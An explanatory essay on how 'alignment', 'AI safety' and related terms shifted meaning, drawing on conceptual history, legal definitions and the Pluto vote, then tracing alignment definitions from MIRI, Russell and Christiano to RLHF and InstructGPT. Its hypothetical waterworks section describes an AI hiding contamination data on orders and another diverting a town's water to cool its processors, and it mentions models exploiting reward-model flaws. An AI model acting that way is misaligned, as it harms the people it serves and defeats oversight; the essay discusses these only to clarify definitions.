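# How changing meanings of "alignment", "AI safety", "AGI" and "frontier model" affect AI research and regulation

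## How terms change meaning and how definitions fix them

Research and regulation in artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a few terms whose meanings shifted as they passed between internet forums, laboratories, contracts and statutes. "Alignment" usually means the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. "AI safety" is the work of preventing harm from AI, though people differ on what it includes. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI of broadly human-level ability, and "frontier model" generally means one of the most capable models of its time.

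Semantic drift is a change over time in what people use a term to refer to. It can lead two researchers to argue over a result when they are studying different problems under the same name. It can also give a company a legal duty, or remove one, when a legislator changes a number in a definition. Philosophers who deliberately rework concepts call this conceptual engineering, but meanings also drift without anyone planning it. Historians have methods for tracing drift, and standards bodies and legislators have methods for limiting it.

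### Words, concepts and expectations

The historian Jordheim explains that "conceptual history" broadly means the study of how, and for what purpose, people have used words in changing historical contexts. The term also has a narrower sense, referring to a set of theories and methods from post-war Germany, where Reinhart Koselleck (1923–2006), Otto Brunner and Werner Conze edited *Geschichtliche Grundbegriffe* ("basic concepts in history"), a dictionary of German political language. Its eight volumes appeared between 1972 and 1997, and some entries run to more than a hundred pages.

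The entries are so long because Koselleck distinguished concepts from mere words. A word has one or more meanings that a dictionary can list. A concept, for him, is a word that has also come to stand for a whole political situation, with its conflicts and hopes. *Begriffsgeschichte and Social History* (Koselleck, 1979) takes as an example a memorandum of September 1807 by Karl August von Hardenberg, a Prussian statesman who wanted to reorganize the state in the light of the French Revolution. Prussian society then consisted of legal orders with unequal privileges, and Hardenberg called the members of all of them *Staatsbürger*, citizens of the state. The word was new and did not appear in the Prussian Civil Code, and Prussians had no set of civil rights that would have given them political rights. Hardenberg was using it to attack the privileges of the upper orders and to invoke a constitution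 that did not yet exist, and a dictionary entry would leave out most of this.

A word can also have several meanings, and a concept can go by several words, so historians search in two directions. Semasiology starts from a word and collects everything it has meant. Onomasiology starts from an idea and collects the words people have used for it. *History of Concepts* (Hampsher-Monk, Tilmans and van Vree, 1998) illustrates the difference with "liberty". A semasiological study would list the senses of the word, while an onomasiological study would look for every expression that designates liberty. Working in only one direction can seriously mislead a historian. *What is "conceptual history"?* (2016) quotes Koselleck on the German *Bund*, a league or federation. A history of that word would not amount to a history of federal problems in the German Empire, because people also dealt with those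 problems under *Einung*, *Bündnis*, *Union*, *Liga* and *Allianz*. Likewise, anyone who searches an archive of AI research for a single term will find the changes in that term but miss work done under other names.

In *The Temporalisation of Concepts*, Koselleck uses "democracy" to show the difference between concepts that sum up what people have lived through and concepts that mostly express what they expect. In the Aristotelian tradition, the word named one of a small set of constitutions, each with its typical form of decay, and an observer could forecast a democracy's future from the record of earlier ones. At the end of the eighteenth century, German supporters of the French Revolution began to call themselves democrats. They held that the aim of democracy, the identity of rulers and ruled, was infinitely distant, and that people had a duty to keep approaching it. The term no longer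 drew its meaning from past experience. Koselleck finds the same structure in "liberalism", "socialism" and "communism", which offered an outline of a future to make up for a lack of common experience.

Koselleck argues that when a concept refers to a future that people cannot judge from experience, nobody can confirm or disprove what its users claim about it, and each social group can use it to mean a different future. "AGI" began as such a term because the people who coined it were naming machines that did not yet exist.

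### What a speaker does with a word

Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, asks what a speaker was doing in using a word. His *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* (2002) builds on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin, and adapts an example from another philosopher, P. F. Strawson. A policeman sees a skater on a pond and remarks that the ice over there is very thin. Anyone who knows English understands the sentence, but understanding the episode also requires seeing that the policeman was warning the skater. Austin called this the illocutionary force of an utterance. He distinguished it from the perlocutionary effects, which are whatever the speaker brings about by speaking. The remark may, for example, persuade, frighten or merely irritate the skater.

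The method is most useful with words that carry approval. In the volume that Hampsher-Monk and colleagues edited, Maurizio Viroli applies it to "reason of state", a new phrase in sixteenth-century Italy. "Reason" and "politics" carried approval because they were associated with limited, law-governed rule in republics. On Viroli's reading, the writer Giovanni Botero transferred that approval to whatever practices kept absolute princes in power. Looking up the individual words would not reveal this change. People who call a project "safety" or "alignment" work may similarly be recommending it as well as describing it.

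A change of meaning can also alter which arguments work. Skinner told Guénard (2019), in *Theories as Social Action*, how this happened with "liberty". Early modern republican writers took liberty to be the status of a person who is not subject to anyone else's will. The prevailing view in English-speaking politics is that liberty means acting without interference. A slave whose master happens to leave him alone is unfree in the republican sense but, to that extent, free in the current one. Republicans could argue that people are free only in a self-governing state, because any other government leaves them subject to somebody else's will. Once liberty means non-interference, that argument fails, and the freest government starts to look like the one that makes the fewest laws. Skinner said that nobody has yet satisfactorily explained when and why the meaning changed.

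Skinner is also cautious about intentions, because an utterance can carry a force that the speaker never intended, as when somebody means only to warn but also informs. He therefore distinguishes the act, which depends on what the speaker intended, from the force, which depends mainly on meaning and context. The distinction matters for definitions because other people use them in ways their drafters did not foresee.

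Koselleck's school and Skinner's disagree about how to study the history of concepts. According to Hampsher-Monk and colleagues, English-speaking scholars stress the agency of particular writers and doubt that a single concept can be separated from its context and traced across centuries, whereas Koselleck's German project describes long processes. This disagreement matters less for AI terms, because most are only a few years or decades old and many of their early uses are in signed and dated documents. It is therefore often possible to ask both what a term had come to mean and what an author was trying to do by using it.

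### How standards bodies define terms

Terminologists try to keep the meanings of terms stable, at least within one field. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two main standards for this work. ISO 1087, *Terminology work and terminology science* (2019), supplies the basic vocabulary, and ISO confirmed it after a review in 2025. ISO 704, *Terminology work* (2022), sets out principles and methods that apply to legal and administrative fields as well as scientific ones.

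ISO's scheme separates things, ideas and labels. An object is "anything perceivable or conceivable", which includes both engines and unicorns. A concept is a "unit of knowledge created by a unique combination of characteristics". A designation is a sign that represents a concept, and a term is a designation that represents a general concept in words. To distinguish these in print, ISO puts terms in double quotation marks, and objects and concepts in single ones.

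This notion of a concept is tidier than Koselleck's, because terminologists consider a concept complete once somebody has settled its characteristics. Koselleck thought that concepts can only be interpreted, not defined as words can, because the disputes over a concept are part of it. The standard does make some allowance for history. According to a note to the definition of "concept", social and cultural background influences how people categorize, and according to another note, the borders of a subject field depend on purpose.

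Every concept has an intension, which is the set of characteristics that make it up, and an extension, which is the "set of all of the objects" to which it corresponds. ISO therefore recognizes two main ways to write a definition. An intensional definition names a broader class and the features that distinguish the thing within it. For instance, a chair is a one-person seat with legs and a back support. The back support is a delimiting characteristic, because without it the definition would also include stools. An extensional definition lists the things a term covers, as in "the Baltic states are Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania". Readers can quickly see that a listed item is covered, but the list doesn't help them classify new items. An intensional definition can handle unforeseen cases, provided people can agree on whether an object has the features.

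To test an intensional definition, a terminologist substitutes it for the term in a sentence and checks that the meaning stays the same. For example, ISO's vocabulary defines the intension of a concept as its set of characteristics, and a characteristic as an "abstraction of a property". Substituting the second definition into the first makes the intension of a concept the set of abstractions of properties that make it up, which is clumsy but correct. Defining "safe system" as "a system that operates safely" fails the test because the substituted text still relies on the word that needed explaining. ISO's *Terminology work* (2021), the draft put to a vote before the current edition, classes circular, inaccurate and negative definitions as deficient and has a separate clause on each.

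ISO 704 also covers mononymy, where a concept has only one term, and monosemy, where a term has only one concept. Terminologists aim for both within a field, but they cannot impose either. ISO standards and official AI glossaries are voluntary, and a group that benefits from an ambiguous word has little reason to give it up.

### Statutory definitions and proxies

Legislators can use a statutory definition to set what a term means for the purposes of a particular law, whatever it means elsewhere. For example, California's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include mollusks, crustaceans, amphibians and invertebrates. The state's Endangered Species Act protects fish, among other groups, but does not mention insects. In 2022 a California appeals court applied the code's definition rather than the ordinary meaning of "fish", and held that four species of bumble bee could qualify for protection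 because bees are invertebrates.

When a law doesn't define a term, courts usually use its ordinary meaning, which can override expert usage. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables under a tariff act, although botanists classify them as fruit.

The ISO draft's annex on other types of definition names these differences. A lexical definition records how people already use a word, as a dictionary does. A précising definition makes an existing meaning more exact, and a stipulative definition assigns a meaning. Statutory definitions are mostly précising or stipulative. Legislators have a good reason to define terms this way, because ordinary words have unclear boundaries and a person who may face a penalty needs to know in advance whether a term applies to them.

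Legislators are often concerned with a property that nobody can measure when the rule has to be applied, so they write the rule around a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property. Drink-driving laws exist because alcohol impairs drivers, but impairment is hard to measure at the roadside, so most US states set a limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The limit catches some people who drive tolerably above it and misses some who drive badly below it. Legislators accept those errors in return for a rule that police can apply with an instrument. They can also change the number without changing the law's purpose, as Utah did when it lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018.

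People also adjust their behaviour to numerical thresholds. French labour law imposed a range of additional obligations on firms with at least 50 employees, and economists found a conspicuous cluster of French firms with 49. Several AI rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model can do. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which is a large practical advantage. But like any proxy, it can misjudge what a model can do and give developers an incentive to stay below the threshold.

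### The 2006 vote on "planet"

Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until 2006. They used a customary list, which had included Pluto since 1930. From 1992 onwards they found more and more icy bodies beyond Neptune, and in 2005 Mike Brown and colleagues announced one, later named Eris, that appeared to be larger than Pluto. This made it hard to explain why Pluto was a planet and Eris was not. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the professional body that approves the names of objects in space, had different procedures for naming planets and minor bodies, so it had to decide which Eris was before naming it.

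A committee of the IAU proposed in August 2006 that any round body in orbit around a star should count, unless it was itself a star or a moon. That would have made twelve planets in the solar system: the familiar nine, plus Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Members objected, and on 24 August, at the IAU's General Assembly in Prague, they voted for a narrower definition. Under it, a planet in the solar system is a body that

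- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions but fails the last because it shares its region with many other bodies. The IAU put it in a new category, "dwarf planet", along with Ceres and Eris. Pluto's mass, shape and orbit stayed the same, but the change in the intension of "planet" removed Pluto from the term's extension. A footnote to the resolution also listed the eight planets by name, so the IAU supplied both an intensional and an extensional definition.

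The resolution gave no figure for how clear a neighbourhood has to be. Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, objected that Earth and Jupiter also share their orbital paths with asteroids. The astronomer Steven Soter answered this kind of objection in 2006 by comparing masses. Earth has more than a million times the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone, whereas Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of the rest of its zone. None of the known bodies comes near the boundary on that measure, so the vague criterion causes no problems in the solar system. It would be harder to apply around other stars, where astronomers often cannot see what else shares a planet's orbit. The IAU's definition does not cover those planets. In 2024 Jean-Luc Margot and colleagues proposed one that would, replacing the test of a cleared orbit with a minimum mass of 10^23 kilograms,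 which in regulation would be called a proxy.

Only about 400 of the IAU's roughly 9,000 members voted, which critics have held against the result ever since. Textbooks adopted the new definition anyway. Some planetary scientists went on calling Pluto a planet, and in 2024 Arizona, where Clyde Tombaugh had discovered it, made Pluto the official state planet by law. Under the substitution test, replacing "planet" in the Arizona statute with the IAU's three conditions makes the statute's description of Pluto false. Arizona's legislators and the IAU used the same term for different concepts, and each had the authority to do so in its own domain.

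### Four questions for any term

With these tools, the history of a term comes down to four questions.

1. What did the term pick out at a given date? The answer should include the cases that people counted, the cases they excluded and the ones they argued over.
2. Who fixed its meaning, and for what purpose? A researcher who wants to name a problem, a company that writes a contract and a legislator who needs an enforceable rule will define the same word differently, and none of them need be making a mistake.
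3. What followed for research or regulation?
4. How could the definition be revised? Some definitions change when usage does. Others need a vote, a new contract or an act of parliament.

It is hardest to tell what a change of term led to, because a new term and a new research agenda can share a cause. Growing interest in small bodies led both to NASA's Dawn mission to Ceres and the asteroid Vesta, and to the IAU's vote to promote Ceres to dwarf planet. NASA launched Dawn in September 2007, a year after the vote, but had selected the mission in 2001, so the new title did not prompt it.

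Social reality may change long before anyone names the change, and a new concept may also help bring a change about. Koselleck's chapter in the collection by Hampsher-Monk and colleagues gives the example of a German encyclopedia of 1820, which celebrated marriage as the union of two people who love each other and used a new word for it, *Liebesehe*, "love-marriage". People had married for love well before then, and economic constraints on who could marry lasted well after. Koselleck thought it plausible that the new idea made such marriages more likely in the long run, but the history of the word could not establish this.

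Timing alone therefore does not show that a definition influenced a decision. Better evidence is a document in which a funder, a court or a company gives the definition as its reason, or a decision that would have come out differently under other wording. The Californian bumble bee case meets that standard because the court relied on the code's definition of "fish", and its reasoning would have failed under the ordinary meaning of the word.

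## "Alignment" as the name of a problem, 2014 to 2018 and the dispute since

The first writers on AI "alignment" wanted a name for a problem that few researchers then took seriously. By 2018 they were using the word for several different tasks: choosing good goals for a very capable machine, having the machine learn what people value, getting it to try to do what its operator wants, and making sure advanced AI turns out well overall.

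### Friendly AI and value alignment

The older name for the problem was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a book-length essay on it in 2001. He and his colleagues distinguished between picking the wrong goals for a machine and picking good goals but building a machine that pursued something else. They intended "Friendly AI" to cover both failures, but the word "friendly" made the problem sound like only a matter of choosing the right goals. A MIRI staff member recalled years later that this was a large part of why the institute wanted a more neutral term.

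In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed a comment to an online debate about the dangers of AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted its main lines. Russell warned that a machine's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any change in a variable the objective leaves out. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. Russell called this the value alignment problem and compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He wanted AI researchers to treat the problem as an ordinary part of their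 field, much as fusion researchers treat containment.

Russell's own approach was to have machines learn human values. In slides for a January conference, Russell (2017) proposed a robot whose only objective is to realize human values. The robot is uncertain at first what those values are and treats human behaviour as the best evidence about them. Under the heading "value alignment", he listed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's values from the agent's observed actions. He also described a game between a human, who knows the value function, and a robot, which must serve that function without knowing it. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the human closely and to be careful when it is unsure.

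On this view, researchers do not have to decide what is good before they build the machine. When Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* raised the worry that alignment would force one set of values on all peoples, Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field believed in such a set. However, he wrote in an essay for Edge that building provably aligned machines "turns moral philosophy into a key industry sector".

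### MIRI's agenda of December 2014

On 23 December, about a month after Russell's comment, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This intensional definition covers only smarter-than-human systems. No machine in 2014 was smarter than people, so no existing system could be aligned or misaligned in this sense.

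Soares and Fallenstein thought that a system which only seemed to behave well would not justify confidence. They described an experiment that used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. The resulting design instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They expected a much more capable system to find stranger shortcuts, so they wanted a theory of why a design should work before anyone relied on it. Their model for such a theory was computer chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the idea lets programmers explain why a practical approximation works.

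The agenda accordingly has six research topics, four of them about designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goal they have:

- how a program can model a world that contains the program itself,
- what makes one decision better than another,
- how to reason about logical facts with limited computing power, and
- how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself.

The two remaining topics are how to make systems tolerate their designers' mistakes and how to make them learn what to value. Most of what MIRI called alignment research was therefore about making systems work "reliably" rather than making them "beneficial".

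### Yudkowsky's definition by outcomes

Yudkowsky (2015) gave a much broader definition on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *AI alignment* defines the subject as the study of how to build very capable AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He created the entry on 26 March 2015 and last updated it on 27 January 2017. Earlier drafts called the field "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory" but already defined it by good real-world outcomes.

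Yudkowsky wanted "alignment" to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket once they have built it. He disliked "control problem" because it sounds as if the rocket is already heading the wrong way and someone has to wrestle with it. He thought "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an optional extra, and observed that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. He was arguing about the force of these words, in Skinner's sense, as much as about what they refer to.

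The rocket image is narrower than the definition. An AI with the right goal could still produce a bad outcome, for instance because it lacks knowledge or because rival states build AI in a hurry. Most of the topics Arbital's *AI alignment* lists under the definition concern an AI's goals and design, but the list also includes arms races, "mindcrime" (the possibility that a machine's computations contain suffering minds) and the question of how intelligent life from Earth can achieve its potential, "whether by AI or otherwise".

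### Christiano's move from "control" to "alignment"

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, initially preferred another word to "alignment". In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, November 2016), he arranged the three terms from broad to narrow. Safety covered all the risks from AI, control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and value alignment meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences.

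The term "control" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the problem to an employer's problem with an employee who has their own interests. In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested to Christiano by email that he call this problem "AI alignment" instead. According to Christiano, Bensinger wanted a term that kept attention on engineering and didn't draw people into debates about bad actors or general moral philosophy. Christiano agreed and renamed his blog. His concept had hardly changed, so searching his writing only for "alignment" would miss most of its early development.

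*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 7 April 2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", a definition that many researchers now know. Christiano had in mind a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect, and learning more would make them better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake.

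In philosophers' terms, Christiano meant "what H wants" *de dicto*, as a description the AI is trying to satisfy, rather than *de re*, as the particular thing that satisfies it. If an AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the AI is still aligned in Christiano's sense because it was trying to get what H wanted. He conceded that a broader definition was defensible, but disliked it because it included many problems that he considered less urgent and that probably needed quite different methods.

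Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody knew how to tell what a machine is trying to do, and the training objective is a poor guide. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to define than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

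Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a fuller argument for the narrow concept. Researchers had usually split the work into defining the right behaviour and then getting a machine to produce it. With that split, a small error in the definition could be disastrous, because a powerful optimizer would exploit it. Shah thought separating motivation from competence was more promising. He argued that people often sincerely try to help each other even though nobody can write down exactly what another person wants. He also argued that a well-meaning system that lacks competence will probably make small mistakes. He admitted that the approach was informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

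Christiano later used the more specific term "intent alignment". In his 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*, he placed it within the larger task of "making AI go well", alongside making AI competent and coping with its effects on society. When asked on the podcast AXRP in 2021 what alignment was, he answered that "a little bit more specifically" he meant intent alignment.

### Three systems under four definitions

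Suppose a town has put a smarter-than-human AI in charge of its waterworks. Three versions of this system show where these definitions differ.

- The obedient system receives an order from the director to hide test results that show contamination. It understands that people will fall ill, and it carries out the order perfectly.
- The blundering system wants to do what the director and the town want, but it misreads a weather forecast and drains the reservoir just before a drought.
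- The self-directed system has come to want as much computing power as possible. It skilfully diverts the town's water to cool its own processors.

| What makes a system aligned | Obedient system | Blundering system | Self-directed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reliably pursues beneficial goals (Soares and Fallenstein) | No, the goal is harmful | Unclear: the goal is good, but "reliably" may require more competence | No |
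| Its objective matches human values (Russell) | No, it disregards what the townspeople value | Yes, the error is about the weather | No |
| Running it produces good outcomes (Yudkowsky) | No | No, if the drought does more harm than the system did good | No |
| It is trying to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | Yes, if the director really wants this | Yes | No |

Yudkowsky was defining a field of research, so his row applies the field's goal to a single machine. All four definitions agree about the self-directed system, the case that worried everyone involved. This helps explain why people could share the word for several years without much trouble. Christiano remarked in 2018 that essentially all of MIRI's work also fitted his narrower definition.

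The definitions also include different kinds of research. Yudkowsky's covers philosophical work on which values a machine ought to have, while Christiano's treats this as a separate problem, except where the work clarifies what it means for an operator to want something. Learning values is central to Russell's programme but was only one of six topics in MIRI's agenda. Only Yudkowsky's definition includes forecasts of how quickly AI will gain abilities. Christiano asked whether the broad definition also counted better weather prediction as alignment research, since it would have saved the reservoir. If it did, he thought, the definition failed to separate alignment from ordinary progress in AI.

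### Wei Dai's objection

When a forum republished Christiano's post in late 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objected to the narrow definition. He believed MIRI had used the word more broadly first and that its meaning should have priority. He also thought Christiano's wording made some urgent problems look secondary. For example, a well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or offer them new and irresistible addictions. It might also sincerely try to help them with moral questions but produce persuasive arguments that were wrong. Dai also worried that readers who knew MIRI's definition would mistake optimism about Christiano's work for optimism about the whole problem.

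Christiano replied that MIRI's 2014 definition was practically the same as his. Dai disagreed, because an operator can be mistaken about their own values. An AI that tries to carry out the operator's mistaken wish is aligned in Christiano's sense but is not pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano answered that he meant "want" as an idealized preference rather than a passing wish. Dai doubted that readers would understand an everyday word that way, and the ordinary meaning of "want" supports him.

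They also disagreed about priorities, which Christiano acknowledged nobody should settle by definition. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 years at more than one in three, measuring the years by the pace of change rather than the calendar. In that case, he guessed, failures of alignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value. That is a loss of roughly 0.3% per year (a third of 20%, spread over 20 years). He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective. Dai thought the two dangers were comparable. He estimated that about 20 people worked full-time on AI motivation and nobody on the corruption of human values, so even Christiano's ratio justified assigning two people to the latter. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one, so the two men disagreed less about how to divide researchers than about how to use the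 word "alignment".

Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad concept and "AI alignment" for the narrow one. Dai thought this was the best choice, setting aside the terms' history, if everyone would adopt it. But AI researchers had no organization that could put the matter to a vote, and both meanings of "alignment" stayed in use.

The argument resumed in February 2023, after the researcher David Krueger proposed using "alignment" only for intent alignment. Dai wanted to return to the broader meaning, partly because researchers were by then posting on the AI Alignment Forum. His main evidence was the Arbital entry. He also cited a call for funding applications in which Christiano's own *AI alignment topics* defined AI alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". One topic Christiano offered to fund was how to define the right behaviour for an AI.

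Christiano had assumed that the Arbital entry was written after he changed terms, because the site showed no date and the Internet Archive first captured the page in late 2017. He accepted the correction but still considered the definition terrible. He argued that most people in AI think their work helps produce good outcomes, so almost all of them could call it alignment research. The definition would cover making an AI better at politics so that it didn't accidentally start a war, he said, although few people at the time would have called that value alignment.

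Christiano also argued that MIRI had not consistently used the broad meaning. Dai had cited Yudkowsky's May 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky introduced the subject there with a robot whose utility function is misaligned with ours, which is a problem about goals. Soares (2017) also supports Christiano's argument. Soares, who by then led MIRI, described one of his own talks as being about aligning AI "with operators' goals".

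The documents support part of each case. Dai was right that a broad definition existed before Christiano adopted the word in 2017. But the earliest definitions, from late 2014, concern a machine's goals rather than everything that affects the outcome, so the broad meaning was not the original one either. The MIRI staff member who recalled the search for a neutral name also said that the institute had coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment" but had apparently failed to agree with him on what it meant. The staff member thought the broad concept was worth keeping because researchers who focus on a tidy technical problem can lose sight of the outcome they want.

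### Replacement terms

"Intent alignment" has been the most successful of the proposed replacements, but its meaning has shifted too. The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains it as "the AI behaves as intended". The blundering waterworks system is intent-aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to help, but not by the essay's, because it does not behave as anybody intended. "Outcome alignment", the natural name for the broad concept, appears mainly in discussions of terminology.

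Bensinger was willing to use "AGI existential safety" for the broad goal of making the transition to AGI go well. A comment on the forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes him calling it the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms. The variant "AI existential safety" has gained some institutional use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from technology, offers fellowships in "AI existential safety", and the book chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* has the phrase in its subtitle.

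Another forum contributor suggested replacing "alignment" with two new words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. The contributor compared using "alignment" for both to having one name for designing engines and writing navigation software. In informal Twitter polls, people had split fairly evenly between the two meanings. The contributor feared that without a word for choosing goals, researchers would drift towards aimability because they could more easily show measurable progress there. Neither word has come into general use.

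People therefore still use "alignment" in incompatible ways. On LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, the wiki entry *AI alignment* still opened with Yudkowsky's definition after an edit in February 2025. Forum writers were still linking to Christiano's post in September 2026. One forum post that links to it, from July 2026, is titled "A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People", which would be close to a contradiction under the wiki's definition.

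*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that this ambiguity makes AI seem safer than it is. Researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" often mean that it appears to follow instructions. Listeners may conclude that the model shares their values well enough to act without supervision, or that somebody has verified its motives. This misunderstanding could plausibly cause harm, but the essay gives no example of it changing a decision.

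## "Alignment" as a training method and a measured property

While forum writers debated what "alignment" ought to mean, AI companies were applying the word to the training of language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. It could translate, summarize and answer questions, but it did not follow instructions, so users had to write text that the answer was likely to follow. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of typing a list of English fruit names with their French translations and leaving the last translation blank. A company that wanted to sell such a model widely had to train it to do what customers asked, and researchers called this training "alignment". The word had earlier meant getting an AI to want to do what people want, but according to the essay, many researchers now used it to mean only getting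 language models to do what people want.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and others first used on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

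1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
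3. The language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its answers would score higher.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. If two answers to a prompt score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. A contractor who ranks nine answers to a single prompt supplies 36 pairwise comparisons.

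A language model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model by producing answers that score well but that people would dislike. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, which grew as the model moved away from the version that only imitated the contractors. Some flaws remained. OpenAI had asked the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

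### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

OpenAI's researchers took their working definition of alignment from Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", or "HHH". Askell and colleagues chose these criteria because they are simple and memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI.

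An appendix defines alignment more generally, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. An agent whose only desire is to see another's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with it, even if a mistaken belief causes it to fail. This is close to Christiano's definition. Askell and colleagues argue that an assistant could hardly always be helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people without being highly aligned with them. The appendix therefore treats the three criteria as evidence of alignment, whereas the main text uses them to define it.

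This change greatly widened the range of systems the term could describe. Soares and Fallenstein's definition had covered no existing system, but under the HHH definition a researcher could test an ordinary chatbot for alignment and report a score. Askell and colleagues tested models that had been given a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt raised the models' scores on HHH tests. The models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

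Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they had not settled whether an AI should be aligned with users, developers or humanity, or how it should combine conflicting wishes. They considered adding a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intend. They thought the right list of criteria depends on which behaviours deserve particular attention. Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), describes the definition as pragmatic and raises the concern that such training might make models aligned only "on the surface".

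### What InstructGPT's raters measured

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 received a prompt written to help it follow instructions. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation and reinforcement training took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

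Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the definition of alignment had long been "a vague and confusing topic". They wanted a model that acts as its users intend. They used the HHH criteria to make that measurable, but each criterion became narrower in practice.

- Helpfulness mainly meant that contractors preferred the answer. They had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.
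- Honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. The researchers could not read its beliefs, so they checked whether its statements were true.
- Harmlessness at first meant that contractors did not consider an answer potentially harmful. This required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, so the researchers asked about specific features instead, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

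These measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Most InstructGPT models gave truthful answers more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which people had preferred to GPT-3 but which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The obedient waterworks system, which hides test results on the director's orders, might therefore have earned a high reward in training.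 Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, defines alignment by what a model is trying to do, but no test examined this.

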